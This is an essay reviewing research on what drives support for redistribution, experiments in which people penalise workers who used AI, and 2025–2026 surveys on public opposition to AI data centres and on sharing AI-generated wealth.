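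People who want to tax the rich may feel for the poor, resent the rich or expect to gain money themselves. *Support for redistribution is shaped by compassion, envy, and self-interest* (Sznycer, Lopez Seal and colleagues, 2017) measured all three motives in the United States, Britain, India and Israel, in a project with 13 studies and 6,024 participants. Each motive independently predicted support for redistribution. The standardised coefficients were 0.28 to 0.39 for compassion, 0.18 to 0.30 for expected personal gain and 0.10 to 0.14 for envy. A coefficient of 0.1 for envy means people one standard deviation more envious were a tenth of a standard deviation more supportive.

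Envy was the weakest of the three predictors, which together explained only 13 to 28 percent of the variation in support. Envy did not differ by party in the United States, although Democrats favoured redistribution more than Republicans and Libertarians did.

Sznycer and colleagues also asked participants in the United States, Britain and India to choose between two imaginary tax policies. Under one, the rich paid an extra 10 percent in tax and the poor received an additional sum. Under the other, the rich paid an extra 50 percent and the poor received half that sum. The researchers explained that the rich earned more when taxes were low, so the lower tax produced more revenue for the poor. In each country, between 14 and 18 percent still preferred the higher tax.

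Envy was the only reliable predictor of this choice. With each additional point on the envy scale, the odds of choosing the higher tax were 23 percent greater in the United States, 47 percent in India and 43 percent in Britain. General support for redistribution did not reliably predict the choice, so most people who favour redistribution do not want to hurt the rich at the expense of the poor.

The choice resembles money burning, but it was hypothetical and cost participants nothing. Some may have doubted that a higher tax would raise less for the poor, and others may have wanted to limit the power of the rich. The poor gained something under both policies, so the higher tax was not pure levelling down.

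A British replication found a weaker result for envy. In *Who supports redistribution?*, Lin and Bates surveyed 206 people and confirmed the effects of compassion and self-interest, but the coefficient for envy was 0.06 and not statistically significant. A sample of this size would often miss an effect as small as the original one. In a second study of 304 people, they tested whether envy is better understood as two emotions, one benign and one malicious.

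Sznycer and colleagues found that a taste for fairness did not predict support for redistribution. They measured it either as a belief that the same laws and standards should apply to everyone or as a preference for small differences in payoffs within a group. In *Sharing the Wealth*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the research, Sznycer says other meanings of fairness may still play a role. One obvious candidate is whether the rich earned their money, since neither measure covers it.

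### Inequality that people think fair

Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *What do people value in equality?*, point out that demand for redistribution has stagnated, even among people with low incomes, while inequality within countries has grown. The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom offered an explanation in *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017). They argued that people object to unfairness rather than to inequality itself, and prefer fair inequality to unfair equality.

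Kerschbamer's test cannot distinguish inequality aversion from a concern for fairness. Nobody in it has done anything to earn the money, so an equal split is also the fair one, and a person who cares only about fairness looks inequality averse.

In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) separated fairness from equality in an experiment with representative samples of Americans and Norwegians. In this kind of experiment, two workers complete a task and one of them initially gets all the money. A spectator with no money at stake then decides how much to move to the other. The worker who gets the money is chosen at random in one condition and is the more productive one in another. In a third, the choice is random again, but half of any money moved is lost. Since spectators compare only other people's earnings, neither envy nor self-interest should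 affect their choices.

The results are in Gini coefficients, which here run from 0, when both workers get the same, to 1, when one gets everything. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) pooled the American results with those from three other representative US samples. Americans accepted about twice as much inequality when the winner had performed better (an average Gini of 0.57) as when the winner was lucky (0.29). They also accept more inequality than Norwegians, by about 0.2 on this scale.

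The cost of redistribution had almost no effect on the American sample in the 2020 study, raising the Gini by a statistically insignificant 0.011. If one worker has $6, the other has nothing, and half of any money moved is lost, a spectator has to take $4 from the first worker to equalise their earnings. Both then have $2, and a third of the total is lost. This is a large price to pay for equality, but unlike money burning, redistribution makes the poorer worker better off.

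Fehr and Charness describe a later study by Almås and colleagues with 65,800 people in 60 countries. On average, basing rewards on performance instead of luck raised the Gini coefficient by 0.26, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.05. Almost three-quarters of people in India and China were libertarians, who let even lucky winners keep everything, compared with 10 to 15 percent in Canada, Australia and Norway. Nearly half of people in those three countries were meritocrats, who equalise lucky gains but let better performers keep more. In most countries, roughly 20 to 30 percent were strict egalitarians, who equalise earned gains too.

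These results support Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom's view for most people, but strict egalitarians are a substantial exception. Fehr and Charness report that 60 percent of the people Fehr and colleagues classified as inequality averse gave some weight to performance, while the other 40 percent always chose an equal split. Inequality itself does seem to bother the second group.

People can also be generous in judging what someone has earned. Fehr and Charness cite four studies in which most participants ignored unequal opportunities when they assessed merit. They judged workers by their actual performance, even after learning that the disadvantaged workers would have done much better with equal opportunities.

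Future business leaders may accept more inequality than the general public. Preuss and colleagues had 271 MBA students at Cornell University act as spectators. On average, the students accepted a Gini of 0.43 when winners were lucky and 0.61 when winners had performed better. Their gap with the general public was wide for luck-based inequality and small for merit-based inequality. They accepted significantly more luck-based inequality than two of the four representative samples, but not significantly more than the other two.

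The students differed most from the Americans in the 2020 study in their response to waste. When redistribution destroyed money, the Gini coefficient of the allocations the students chose rose by 0.21, compared with 0.011 for the Americans. Undergraduate business students at Cornell responded in nearly the same way as the first group of students.

About 44 percent of the MBA students fit none of the usual fairness ideals, compared with 19 percent of the general population. Many of these students were what Preuss and colleagues call moderates, who redistribute more when the winner was lucky but still let the winner keep a premium. The experiment cannot show whether business school teaches such views or attracts people who already hold them.

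### Inequality in life satisfaction

Two British surveys asked about inequality in life satisfaction. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 2,068 people representative of British adults. Respondents rated the value of raising someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a rise from 2 to 3 set at 100. The median respondent gave a rise from 9 to 10 a value of 49.

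Layard and Oparina summarise the answers by making the value of an extra point proportional to U^−0.48, where U is the person's current satisfaction, so a point is worth less the more satisfied the person already is. An exponent of zero would mean that a point is worth the same to society whoever gets it. They call the number 0.48 α, but it measures how an impartial person weighs other people's gains, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's α measures how much a person minds being behind.

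About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their answers showed no aversion to inequality. Among those who found the questions completely clear, the estimate was 0.61, so the overall figure may be too low.

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey that used gambles instead of ratings. Three hundred British adults chose between a guaranteed level of life satisfaction and a gamble that could turn out better or worse, both for themselves and for society. They were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, and this did not depend on their politics.

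The two surveys give different estimates of how strong the aversion is. Layard and Oparina calculate that if raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only between about 2 and 13 in the survey by Cooper and colleagues. They note the same pattern in research on income inequality, where gambles and comparisons of whole societies produce higher estimates than direct questions about redistribution.

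Envy probably does not explain the answers to Layard and Oparina's survey, because people with higher incomes were more averse to inequality. The survey could not easily detect spite, because respondents rated improvements from 0 to 100 and could not say that they wanted satisfied people to become less satisfied. A spiteful respondent could at most rate an improvement as worth nothing, and respondents gave that rating 353 times out of about 14,500.

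## Experiments on how people treat gains made with AI

Most people accept unequal pay when they think the better-paid person has earned it. That is harder to judge when someone has worked with AI, because good results may have taken little effort. In experiments since 2025, people have destroyed more of AI users' earnings than of other people's, and have paid AI users less for work of the same quality. Even when everyone made the same amount, the penalty depended on how they made it, which fits a concern with what people deserve better than it fits envy or spite.

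### Burning the bonuses of AI users

Niszczota and Grützner ran their experiment in two phases. In the first, 143 people in Britain, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, counted emojis in five increasingly difficult grids and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Four had no access to AI. The others could click a button on each grid to see an answer that Google's Gemini model had produced in advance. The researchers recorded the clicks of 89 people and asked the other 50 to report their own AI use, which they could misstate. Gemini often miscounted emojis at the time, so the researchers used only grids that it had counted correctly.

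In the second phase, the 491 participants who decided whether to burn money, a representative British sample, saw the grids but did not have to count anything. Each made 13 decisions. One concerned a worker without access to AI, six concerned workers recorded as using AI on zero to five grids, and six concerned workers who reported using it on zero to five grids. Every worker had answered all five grids correctly and earned the full £1.00. The researchers then chose one of the 13 decisions at random and carried it out.

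Participants burned 9.8 percent of the bonus on average when the worker had no access to AI, and the median participant burned nothing. The table shows what they burned when the worker had access.

| Grids solved with AI | Average burned, recorded use | Median burned, recorded use | Average burned, self-reported use | Median burned, self-reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 0% | 11.5% | 0% |
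| 1 | 13.7% | 5% | 14.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 10% | 18.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 15% | 23.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 20% | 28.4% | 15% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 20% | 32.3% | 15% |

Participants differed widely in how they treated workers who had used AI on every grid. On average they destroyed 36 percent of these workers' bonuses, but half destroyed 20 percent or less. The other half must therefore have destroyed at least 51 percent on average.

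The design may have encouraged some of this burning. Participants had to move a slider even if they wanted to burn nothing. They also saw a series of workers who differed only in their use of AI, which may have led them to think that AI use ought to matter. When the worker's use was on record, the median participant spent exactly one penny per AI-assisted grid, up to four pence, so some people may have just matched the number on the screen. Niszczota and Grützner found the same rise when they analysed only the first set of AI users that each participant saw, but that set still contained six workers with different levels of use.

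One of the two attention checks also had a high failure rate, at 44.9 percent of participants. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who failed either check, but they excluded only those who failed both. The planned rule would have left 267 people, whose burning followed the same pattern.

### Whether desert explains the burning

In the economic models, envy and spite depend only on how much money each person has. A worker's use of AI should therefore have made no difference, whether participants compared only bonuses or total pay, in which they were already ahead. Envy and spite of this kind could explain why participants burned roughly 10 percent when a worker had used no AI, but not why they burned a further 26 percentage points when a worker had used it throughout.

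The lower figure also limits how many participants could have been strongly spiteful. If the average participant burned 9.8 percent of the bonus of a worker without AI, at most about one in ten could have burned all of it.

A more complicated kind of envy could depend on whether a worker used AI. People may subtract the burden of the work from the pay, so that £1.00 for clicking a button five times looks better than £1.00 for counting five grids. Suppose that participants put the burden of counting all five grids at 44 pence. A worker who counted unaided would then be only 16 pence ahead of a participant with 40 pence, and an envious participant would burn 20 pence of the worker's money to close the gap. A worker who used AI throughout would be 60 pence ahead and would lose 75 pence. If just under half of the participants were envious in this way, the average amounts burned would be close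 to those in the table.

However, the other participants would then never burn anything, so the median would be zero at every level of AI use. The actual median was above zero as soon as a worker had used AI once. A version in which people value effort differently might also fit the medians, and this experiment cannot rule it out. But this kind of envy already resembles a concern for what people deserve, because people who feel it resent money less when someone worked hard for it.

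The idea that people should get what they deserve predicts the pattern more directly. Someone who thinks people deserve no pay for grids solved with AI would burn 20 pence for each such grid. On average, participants burned about 5 pence more for each one. They may have thought AI users deserved some of the money, or they may have been reluctant to pay to burn it or to cause someone else a loss.

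Retribution is harder to rule out. Participants had read that workers were free to use the AI, but they still rated heavier users as lazier and less competent, and those who rated a worker as lazier burned more of that worker's bonus. They may have been punishing laziness as well as removing unearned money. However, they gave these ratings after deciding how much to burn, so some may have been justifying their decision, as Niszczota and Grützner acknowledge. An experiment could separate the two motives by forcing some workers to use the AI's answers, because those workers would earn their money just as easily but participants could not blame them for it.

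### Suspicion and familiarity

Participants burned slightly more from workers who said they had not used AI than from workers whose records showed that they had not (11.5 percent against 9.7 percent). Niszczota and Grützner conclude that people are suspicious of such denials, which would put honest workers in a difficult position. The difference is statistically significant in their main analysis, but it is less than half the increase in burning from a single AI-assisted grid. A difference of this size would arise if participants suspected that a little under half of the workers who denied using AI had used it on one grid.

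The evidence for this suspicion is also weaker than the evidence for the effect of AI use. When the analysis included only the first set of AI users each participant saw, the estimated difference was no smaller, but much less certain and no longer statistically significant. Participants also did not burn significantly more from workers who denied using AI than from workers who had no access to it.

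Among heavy users the difference was reversed. Participants burned 32.3 percent from workers who admitted using AI on all five grids and 35.8 percent from those whose records showed it. The researchers suggest that people believe workers who admit heavy use. That would explain equal burning, but participants burned less after an admission, which suggests that they also gave workers some credit for honesty.

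Workers in the self-report group had to state how often they had used AI. In ordinary life, people who want to hide their AI use can say nothing, which may attract less suspicion than denying it when others admit to it.

Participants who used AI models regularly also penalised AI users, but their burning rose less steeply with the worker's use of AI. Interest in technology and self-rated knowledge of AI models made no such difference. Regular users may have learned to see AI as a normal tool, or they may have sympathised with people like themselves. Alternatively, people who consider AI use cheating may avoid it. The experiment did not vary how much participants used AI, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

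### Paying AI users less

Decisions about employees' pay are a better test of desert, because an employer has little reason to envy a worker over a small bonus. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies with 3,846 participants, most of whom imagined hiring or managing someone. In the first study, participants offered a graphic designer an average of $47 to create an advertisement, but $33 if the designer planned to use AI. The designer expected the job to take about an hour in both cases.

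Two of the studies used real workers and real money. In one, 140 participants read four social media posts and divided a $1.00 bonus among the writers. The researchers had randomly labelled two of the writers as AI users. Those two received 35 cents between them, and the other two 65 cents. In the other, 505 participants each read one post and chose a bonus of up to $5.00 for its writer. They gave an average of $2.28 to writers labelled as AI users and $3.27 to the rest.

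Spite cannot explain the first result, since participants could only move parts of the dollar from one writer to another, not destroy them. Envy is also unlikely, because the money was not theirs and they had no reason to envy one writer more than another. But reducing a bonus cost participants nothing, so neither study shows that people would pay to penalise an AI user.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants directly how much credit a worker deserved. In one study, participants thought that a designer who used AI deserved less credit, and this difference statistically accounted for about $6 of an $11 gap in pay. Participants answered the question about credit after setting the pay, so here too they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. In another study, lower credit was linked to a cut of about $27 in a $100 bonus when the bonus was only the company's custom, and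 about $17 when the worker's contract required it. People seem less willing to act on a judgement about what someone deserves when it conflicts with a promise.

Participants offered an average of $49 to a designer who worked alone, $35 to one who used AI and $54 to one who worked with another designer. Designers do less of the work personally with either kind of help, so personal effort alone does not explain the differences in pay. Kim and colleagues conclude that people penalise help from AI in particular and not help in general. Participants may also have assumed that the payment had to cover two people, or may have wanted to reward all the human work that went into the advertisement. The emoji experiment had no such comparison, so it cannot show whether people would also have burned the bonuses of workers who got their answers from a friend.

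Who provides the AI may matter as well. In one study, participants imagined running a small business whose productivity had risen slightly. When they had no explanation for the rise, 79 percent wanted to increase their employees' pay, compared with 52 percent when the rise came mainly from AI tools they had bought for the staff. Participants may have thought the employees had done less to earn a raise, or that the gain belonged to the owner who supplied the tools.

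Judgements about ability can also produce a penalty. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings helped determine who would be invited back at double pay. Freelancers whose AI use was private changed their answers to match the AI in 30.5 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent among those who knew the evaluator would see how often they did this. The second group was also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent.

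Some of the freelancers later rated one another. They were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and their pay depended on that person's accuracy in another round of the same AI-assisted task. They still marked people down for relying on AI, and accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a person's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. The raters had nothing to gain by holding an AI user back, so envy is again a poor explanation. They may have believed that people who relied on AI had poor judgement and would do worse next time. Such a belief gave participants in the emoji experiment no practical reason to burn money, because the work was already finished.

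### When only some people have AI

Unequal access to AI may not be enough to make people withhold money from one another. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 484 people in two games. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount is multiplied, and the second player decides how much to return. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or try to gain at the other's expense. In some pairs, one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew this.

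Access to the chatbot did not significantly change how often people cooperated. Players without it saw those who had it as less warm and more competitive, and expected less cooperation from them in the trust game. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect on behaviour. Unlike the burning experiment, it also gave players no easily earned bonus to object to as undeserved, because the researchers decided who got the chatbot and it gave advice instead of doing paid work.

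In *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, Vesely and Amaris (2025) had 750 participants choose their preferred income distributions in hypothetical scenarios. Participants preferred more equal distributions when AI could account for the initial income differences than when it could not. They describe the shift as "not dramatic" and conclude that it does not by itself call for a fundamental change in redistributive policy. The result is consistent with people seeing income from AI as partly unearned, but it does not suggest that they apply a completely different standard to it.

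Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, designed an experiment to test this idea with real money. It follows the spectator design of Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in which an outside spectator decides whether to redistribute two workers' earnings. The workers either count zeros in a table or write a short children's story about a space adventure, with or without a chatbot. The better performer in each pair initially gets €6 and the other gets nothing. When the workers have a chatbot, the spectator also learns which worker relied on it more.

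The researchers presented the design and their predictions in November 2025, but no results. They expect AI to make no difference to redistribution in the counting task, where people may see it as a useful tool. In the writing task, they expect spectators to redistribute more when workers had a chatbot, because people may see using it as cheating. They expect even more redistribution when another AI judged the stories.

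The emoji experiment casts some doubt on the first prediction, because counting emojis is also routine work and participants still penalised AI use heavily. However, those participants judged one worker at a time. A spectator who sees two workers with the same chatbot may conclude that the loser could have used it just as much.

### From a small bonus to a whole future

The stakes were as small as in earlier burning experiments. In the emoji experiment, destroying a worker's entire bonus cost 20 pence, but only one decision in 13 counted, so the expected cost of each such choice was about 1.5 pence. These choices do not show how much income or medical progress anyone would give up to stop others from gaining more.

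The AI users in these experiments were also ordinary people who had saved themselves some work. If advanced AI creates great wealth, much of it may go to AI companies and their shareholders. People might think these owners deserve their gains because they invented something or risked their money, or they might equally think the owners were lucky or profited from other people's work. We can't tell which view people will take from how they judge someone who skipped an hour of designing or a few minutes of counting. The AI users in the emoji experiment also had not harmed the people judging them, whereas some people may lose their jobs to AI.

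Burning a bonus also leaves everyone else's money untouched, whereas stopping advanced AI would take benefits from people who are poor or ill, and possibly from the person who wants to stop it. None of the experiments let participants decide whether an AI system should exist. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that participants were reacting more to the character of the users than to the technology, so someone who burned an AI user's whole bonus might still be glad that the AI was available.

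Niszczota and Grützner note that penalties could differ for creative or personal tasks, where people may value the human contribution more. They also think their experiment may understate the willingness to punish, since Prolific users tend to be comfortable with technology and may favour fellow users of the platform. In everyday life, people can also show disapproval without giving up as much, for example by trusting an AI user less or leaving them out of a project.

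Two registered survey experiments deal with AI's effects on whole economies. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, planned to give each participant either one of six short briefings about AI, including one on global inequality in AI capacity, or no briefing. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, set out to test whether economic literacy affects people's views, and planned to measure support for redistribution, taxes on capital and regulation of AI. These designs can test whether beliefs about AI's effects change the policies people support, but not whether people would accept a loss to keep others from getting ahead, because respondents give up nothing by stating support for a policy.

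## What opinion surveys say about who gains from AI

Most Americans think AI is bad for society, and just over half see a high risk that it will increase economic inequality. But people who oppose data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, mostly give other reasons, such as water use, electricity bills and life in the neighbourhood. Many say they would accept a data centre on better terms, even though its owner would still profit. This suggests self-interest and a wish for fair terms more than envy or spite, though none of these polls measured envy or spite directly.

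### American opinion in late 2026

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Respondents were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

Answers to surveys about AI depend on the options offered. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. In one of the surveys, by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

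Offering a middle option also affects how much opposition surveys find to data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area, 48 percent of them strongly. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. At about the same time, a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found just 49 percent opposed to local data centres, but it let respondents answer that they neither supported nor opposed them. The Annenberg center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had reached 61 percent of 1,320 adults by June and July.

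Voters acted on these views in the November elections. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and the side favouring restrictions won 46. In the CBS News exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, with opposition at 87 percent among Democrats and 62 percent among Republicans.

### The reasons people give

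In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position on data centres in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution. About one in five talked about local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI itself.

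In some surveys, higher electricity bills are the most common worry about data centres. OpenAI paid the pollster TrueDot to survey 1,952 registered voters just before the election. Lundry reports that 23 percent named higher bills as their worry, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid, both at 15 percent, and water use, at 13 percent. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that the share of Americans in Pew surveys who called data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 percent in January to 50 percent in the summer, when Pew questioned 10,548 adults. The share who called them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose more, from 30 to 49 percent.

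The worry people name most often may not be the one that best predicts their position. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey in which the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans what effects they expected from a large local data centre. People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher ones. But that relationship shrank by about half once Ansolabehere took account of beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. But quality of life is a broad idea, and someone who dislikes data centres for any reason, including resentment of their owners, may expect life near one to get worse.

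Other objections are to AI in general. In the ABC News poll, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. A third saw a high risk of human extinction. In another October poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted it kept under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In a survey of more than 7,300 adults the same month, people expected AI to grow the economy but not jobs (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, 2026).

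Many of these complaints reflect distrust. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) summarises an online focus group that the think tank Third Way held with 100 swing voters in June. Participants thought that data centres would benefit somebody, but not them. They complained that companies took tax breaks and then failed to deliver the promised jobs. Sagatelova and Becker conclude that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government, although a group this small cannot represent the country.

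Researchers disagree about how much of the opposition to data centres is about AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, used a randomised experiment to compare data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data centre. The Annenberg surveys suggest otherwise. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months while views of AI barely moved, and 60 percent of heavy AI users opposed them, compared with 64 percent of people who never used AI. A general dislike of AI may account for the level of opposition, but it cannot easily explain the increase.

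### How often people mention inequality

Many people expect AI to benefit some more than others. In the ABC News poll, 54 percent saw a high risk that it would increase economic inequality. In a survey of American workers by Ipsos and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 51 percent said that AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6 percent said that most or all of the benefits would go to workers (*AI at Work*, 2026). Nearly seven in ten Americans support requiring AI companies to share their gains (Diamant, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, 2026).

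But people can agree with a statement about inequality without opposing AI because of it. The table compares surveys that asked about several possible concerns. One of them, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), asked roughly 3,200 adults how much five factors had influenced their view of a local data centre.

| Survey | What people did | Main results | Unequal gains |
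|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | Rated possible risks of AI | High risk of hacking 73%, job losses 65%, losing the ability to make decisions 62% | 54% |
| Gallup, April 2026 | Explained opposition to a local data centre in their own words | Use of resources 50%, quality of life about 20%, economic costs about 20%, pollution 16% | Not among the reasons reported |
| TrueDot, in Lundry, October 2026 | Named a worry about data centres | Electricity bills 23%, harms from AI 15%, strain on the grid 15%, water 13% | Not among the top four |
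| National Security Institute, June 2026 | Rated the influence of five factors | Close to 80% considered all five | Not among the five |
| Salata Institute, November 2025 | Predicted the effects of a local data centre | Higher electricity prices 66%, more pollution 58% | Not asked |

Inequality scores highly only in surveys that list it as a possible answer, and those surveys do not show whether the people who worry about inequality are the ones who oppose AI. Ansolabehere's survey tested several beliefs against one another, but none of them was about who would profit. So none of these surveys shows how much inequality matters after accounting for people's other worries.

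Party differences suggest that worry about inequality is not the main reason people oppose data centres. Only 36 percent of Republicans in the ABC News poll saw a high risk of greater inequality, yet 62 percent of Republican voters in the CBS exit poll opposed a local data centre, so many of them must have had other reasons. Income makes little difference. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of inequality, and Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between richer and poorer people. This does not rule out envy, since nearly everyone is poorer than the owners of the largest AI companies.

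Questions about limiting profits are especially hard to interpret. In a poll by Blue Rose Research, a progressive firm, 55 percent of people agreed with a statement that tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates (Gizmodo, *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*). Because the statement combines a limit on profits with compensation for harm, someone who cared only about displaced workers could agree with it, and so could someone who resented the companies' wealth.

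Perceived danger is a better-tested explanation, at least for support for strict regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between paired hypothetical rules for AI, which varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, among other features. People chose rules that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often. The preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, and it did not depend on whether they were left-wing or right-wing. The experiment did not cover inequality, but it shows that fear can produce support for restrictions across the political spectrum.

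### What would make people accept a data centre

Offering people better terms helps to show why they object to a data centre. If the company pays the extra cost, people who fear higher bills should drop their objection, but people who mainly want the company to lose should not, because it would still get its data centre. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports an October poll in which support for statewide moratoriums on data centres softened if AI companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. This fits self-interest and a demand for fair terms much better than it fits spite.

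Safety rules have a similar effect. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, 57 percent wanted to keep out a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, while 38 percent wanted to keep out one with safety rules (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). Safety rules don't narrow the gap between the owners and everyone else, so the people who changed their minds were probably worried about danger or control.

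The National Security Institute asked 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data centre how large a hypothetical one-time tax rebate for every local resident would have to be for them to support construction. The median answer was $10,000 overall, rising from $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year to $50,000 in those earning more than $150,000. This is what one would expect if people were weighing money against a nuisance, because the same sum matters less to a richer household.

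Envy would make such a deal very difficult. Suppose that a resident with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences compares themselves with a richer owner who gains g dollars from the data centre, while the resident receives a rebate of r. The gap between them grows by g − r, so the rebate leaves the resident better off only if

r > αg / (1 + α)

With α at 0.467, the rebate r must be more than about 32 percent of the owner's gain g to satisfy this resident. A $10,000 rebate would be enough only if the owner gained less than about $31,000, and the owner of a large data centre hopes to gain far more. About half of the non-supporters would accept $10,000 or less, so they either do not compare themselves with the owner or do not much mind the owner gaining more.

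However, 22 percent of non-supporters would accept only payments above $1 million. This group may include people with an all-or-nothing position, but their answers do not show why they hold it. Someone who feared for their water supply, thought AI was dangerous or disliked the idea of selling their support might answer the same way. Respondents also give up nothing by naming an enormous price in a survey.

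Opposition also increases when data centres would be closer to home. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 percent on building data centres nationally, but 52 percent opposed building them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed building them in their own town. Someone who mainly wanted to deny AI companies a profit would object about equally wherever the data centres were built.

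Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters in May. Only 8 percent of data centre opponents, however, knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). In the same survey, 49 percent supported a temporary ban on new construction but only 34 percent would oppose a data centre near their home, so some supporters of a ban would not oppose a data centre nearby. Axios suggests that a pause could force companies and politicians to answer questions about costs, water and who benefits. If so, supporting a pause is a way to bargain.

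### How people want AI wealth shared

For *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about what should happen to the wealth that AI creates. When asked why people should share in this wealth, 46 percent said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent that sharing would compensate for lost jobs, and 13 percent that companies had trained AI on people's data without consent. All three reasons are claims about what people are owed. At most 9 percent gave any other reason, such as a dislike of inequality itself.

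If a global fund had to choose where to start, 64 percent of respondents wanted the money to go first to the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. This is the opposite of levelling down, but the questions were about distributing money and gave people little chance to say they wanted the rich to have less.

When participants had to choose between a future with guaranteed jobs and one with a guaranteed income, 52 percent chose jobs and 39 percent chose income. Those who preferred jobs said that work gives people an identity, a purpose and contact with others. Some feared that idleness would lead to crime or addiction. Only 10 percent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed "laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with 75 percent of participants in Indonesia.

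Envy explains none of these objections well, because a guaranteed income goes to everyone and puts nobody ahead. The complaint about laziness partly resembles the penalties for AI users in experiments, where people seemed to object to money that came without effort. But some respondents expected to become lazy themselves, so they were not only judging what others deserved.

Distrust of governments may also shape what people want. When asked about a community that had lost jobs to AI, 57 percent of respondents preferred free public services and only 10 percent preferred cash. Yet 67 percent wanted a global AI fund to send cash directly to people, and 9 percent supported government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. In its survey, 56 percent distrusted their government,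 and corruption was the most common concern about an AI wealth fund.

The survey does not represent the world's population. Participants came from the online platform Prolific, 67 percent were under 35, and almost all encountered AI at least once a week. People who reject AI altogether were probably rare among them.

### Who people expect to lose

If inequality makes people hostile to AI, the hostility should be greater in more unequal countries. Shoss and Ciarlante (2022), in *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, tested a version of this idea with a 2017 Eurobarometer survey of the European Union. People in countries with higher Gini coefficients were more likely to see AI and robots as a threat to jobs in general. This remained true after the researchers accounted for people's fears about their own jobs, their skills with technology and their demographics.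 A broader index of inequality in income, education and life expectancy gave a similar result.

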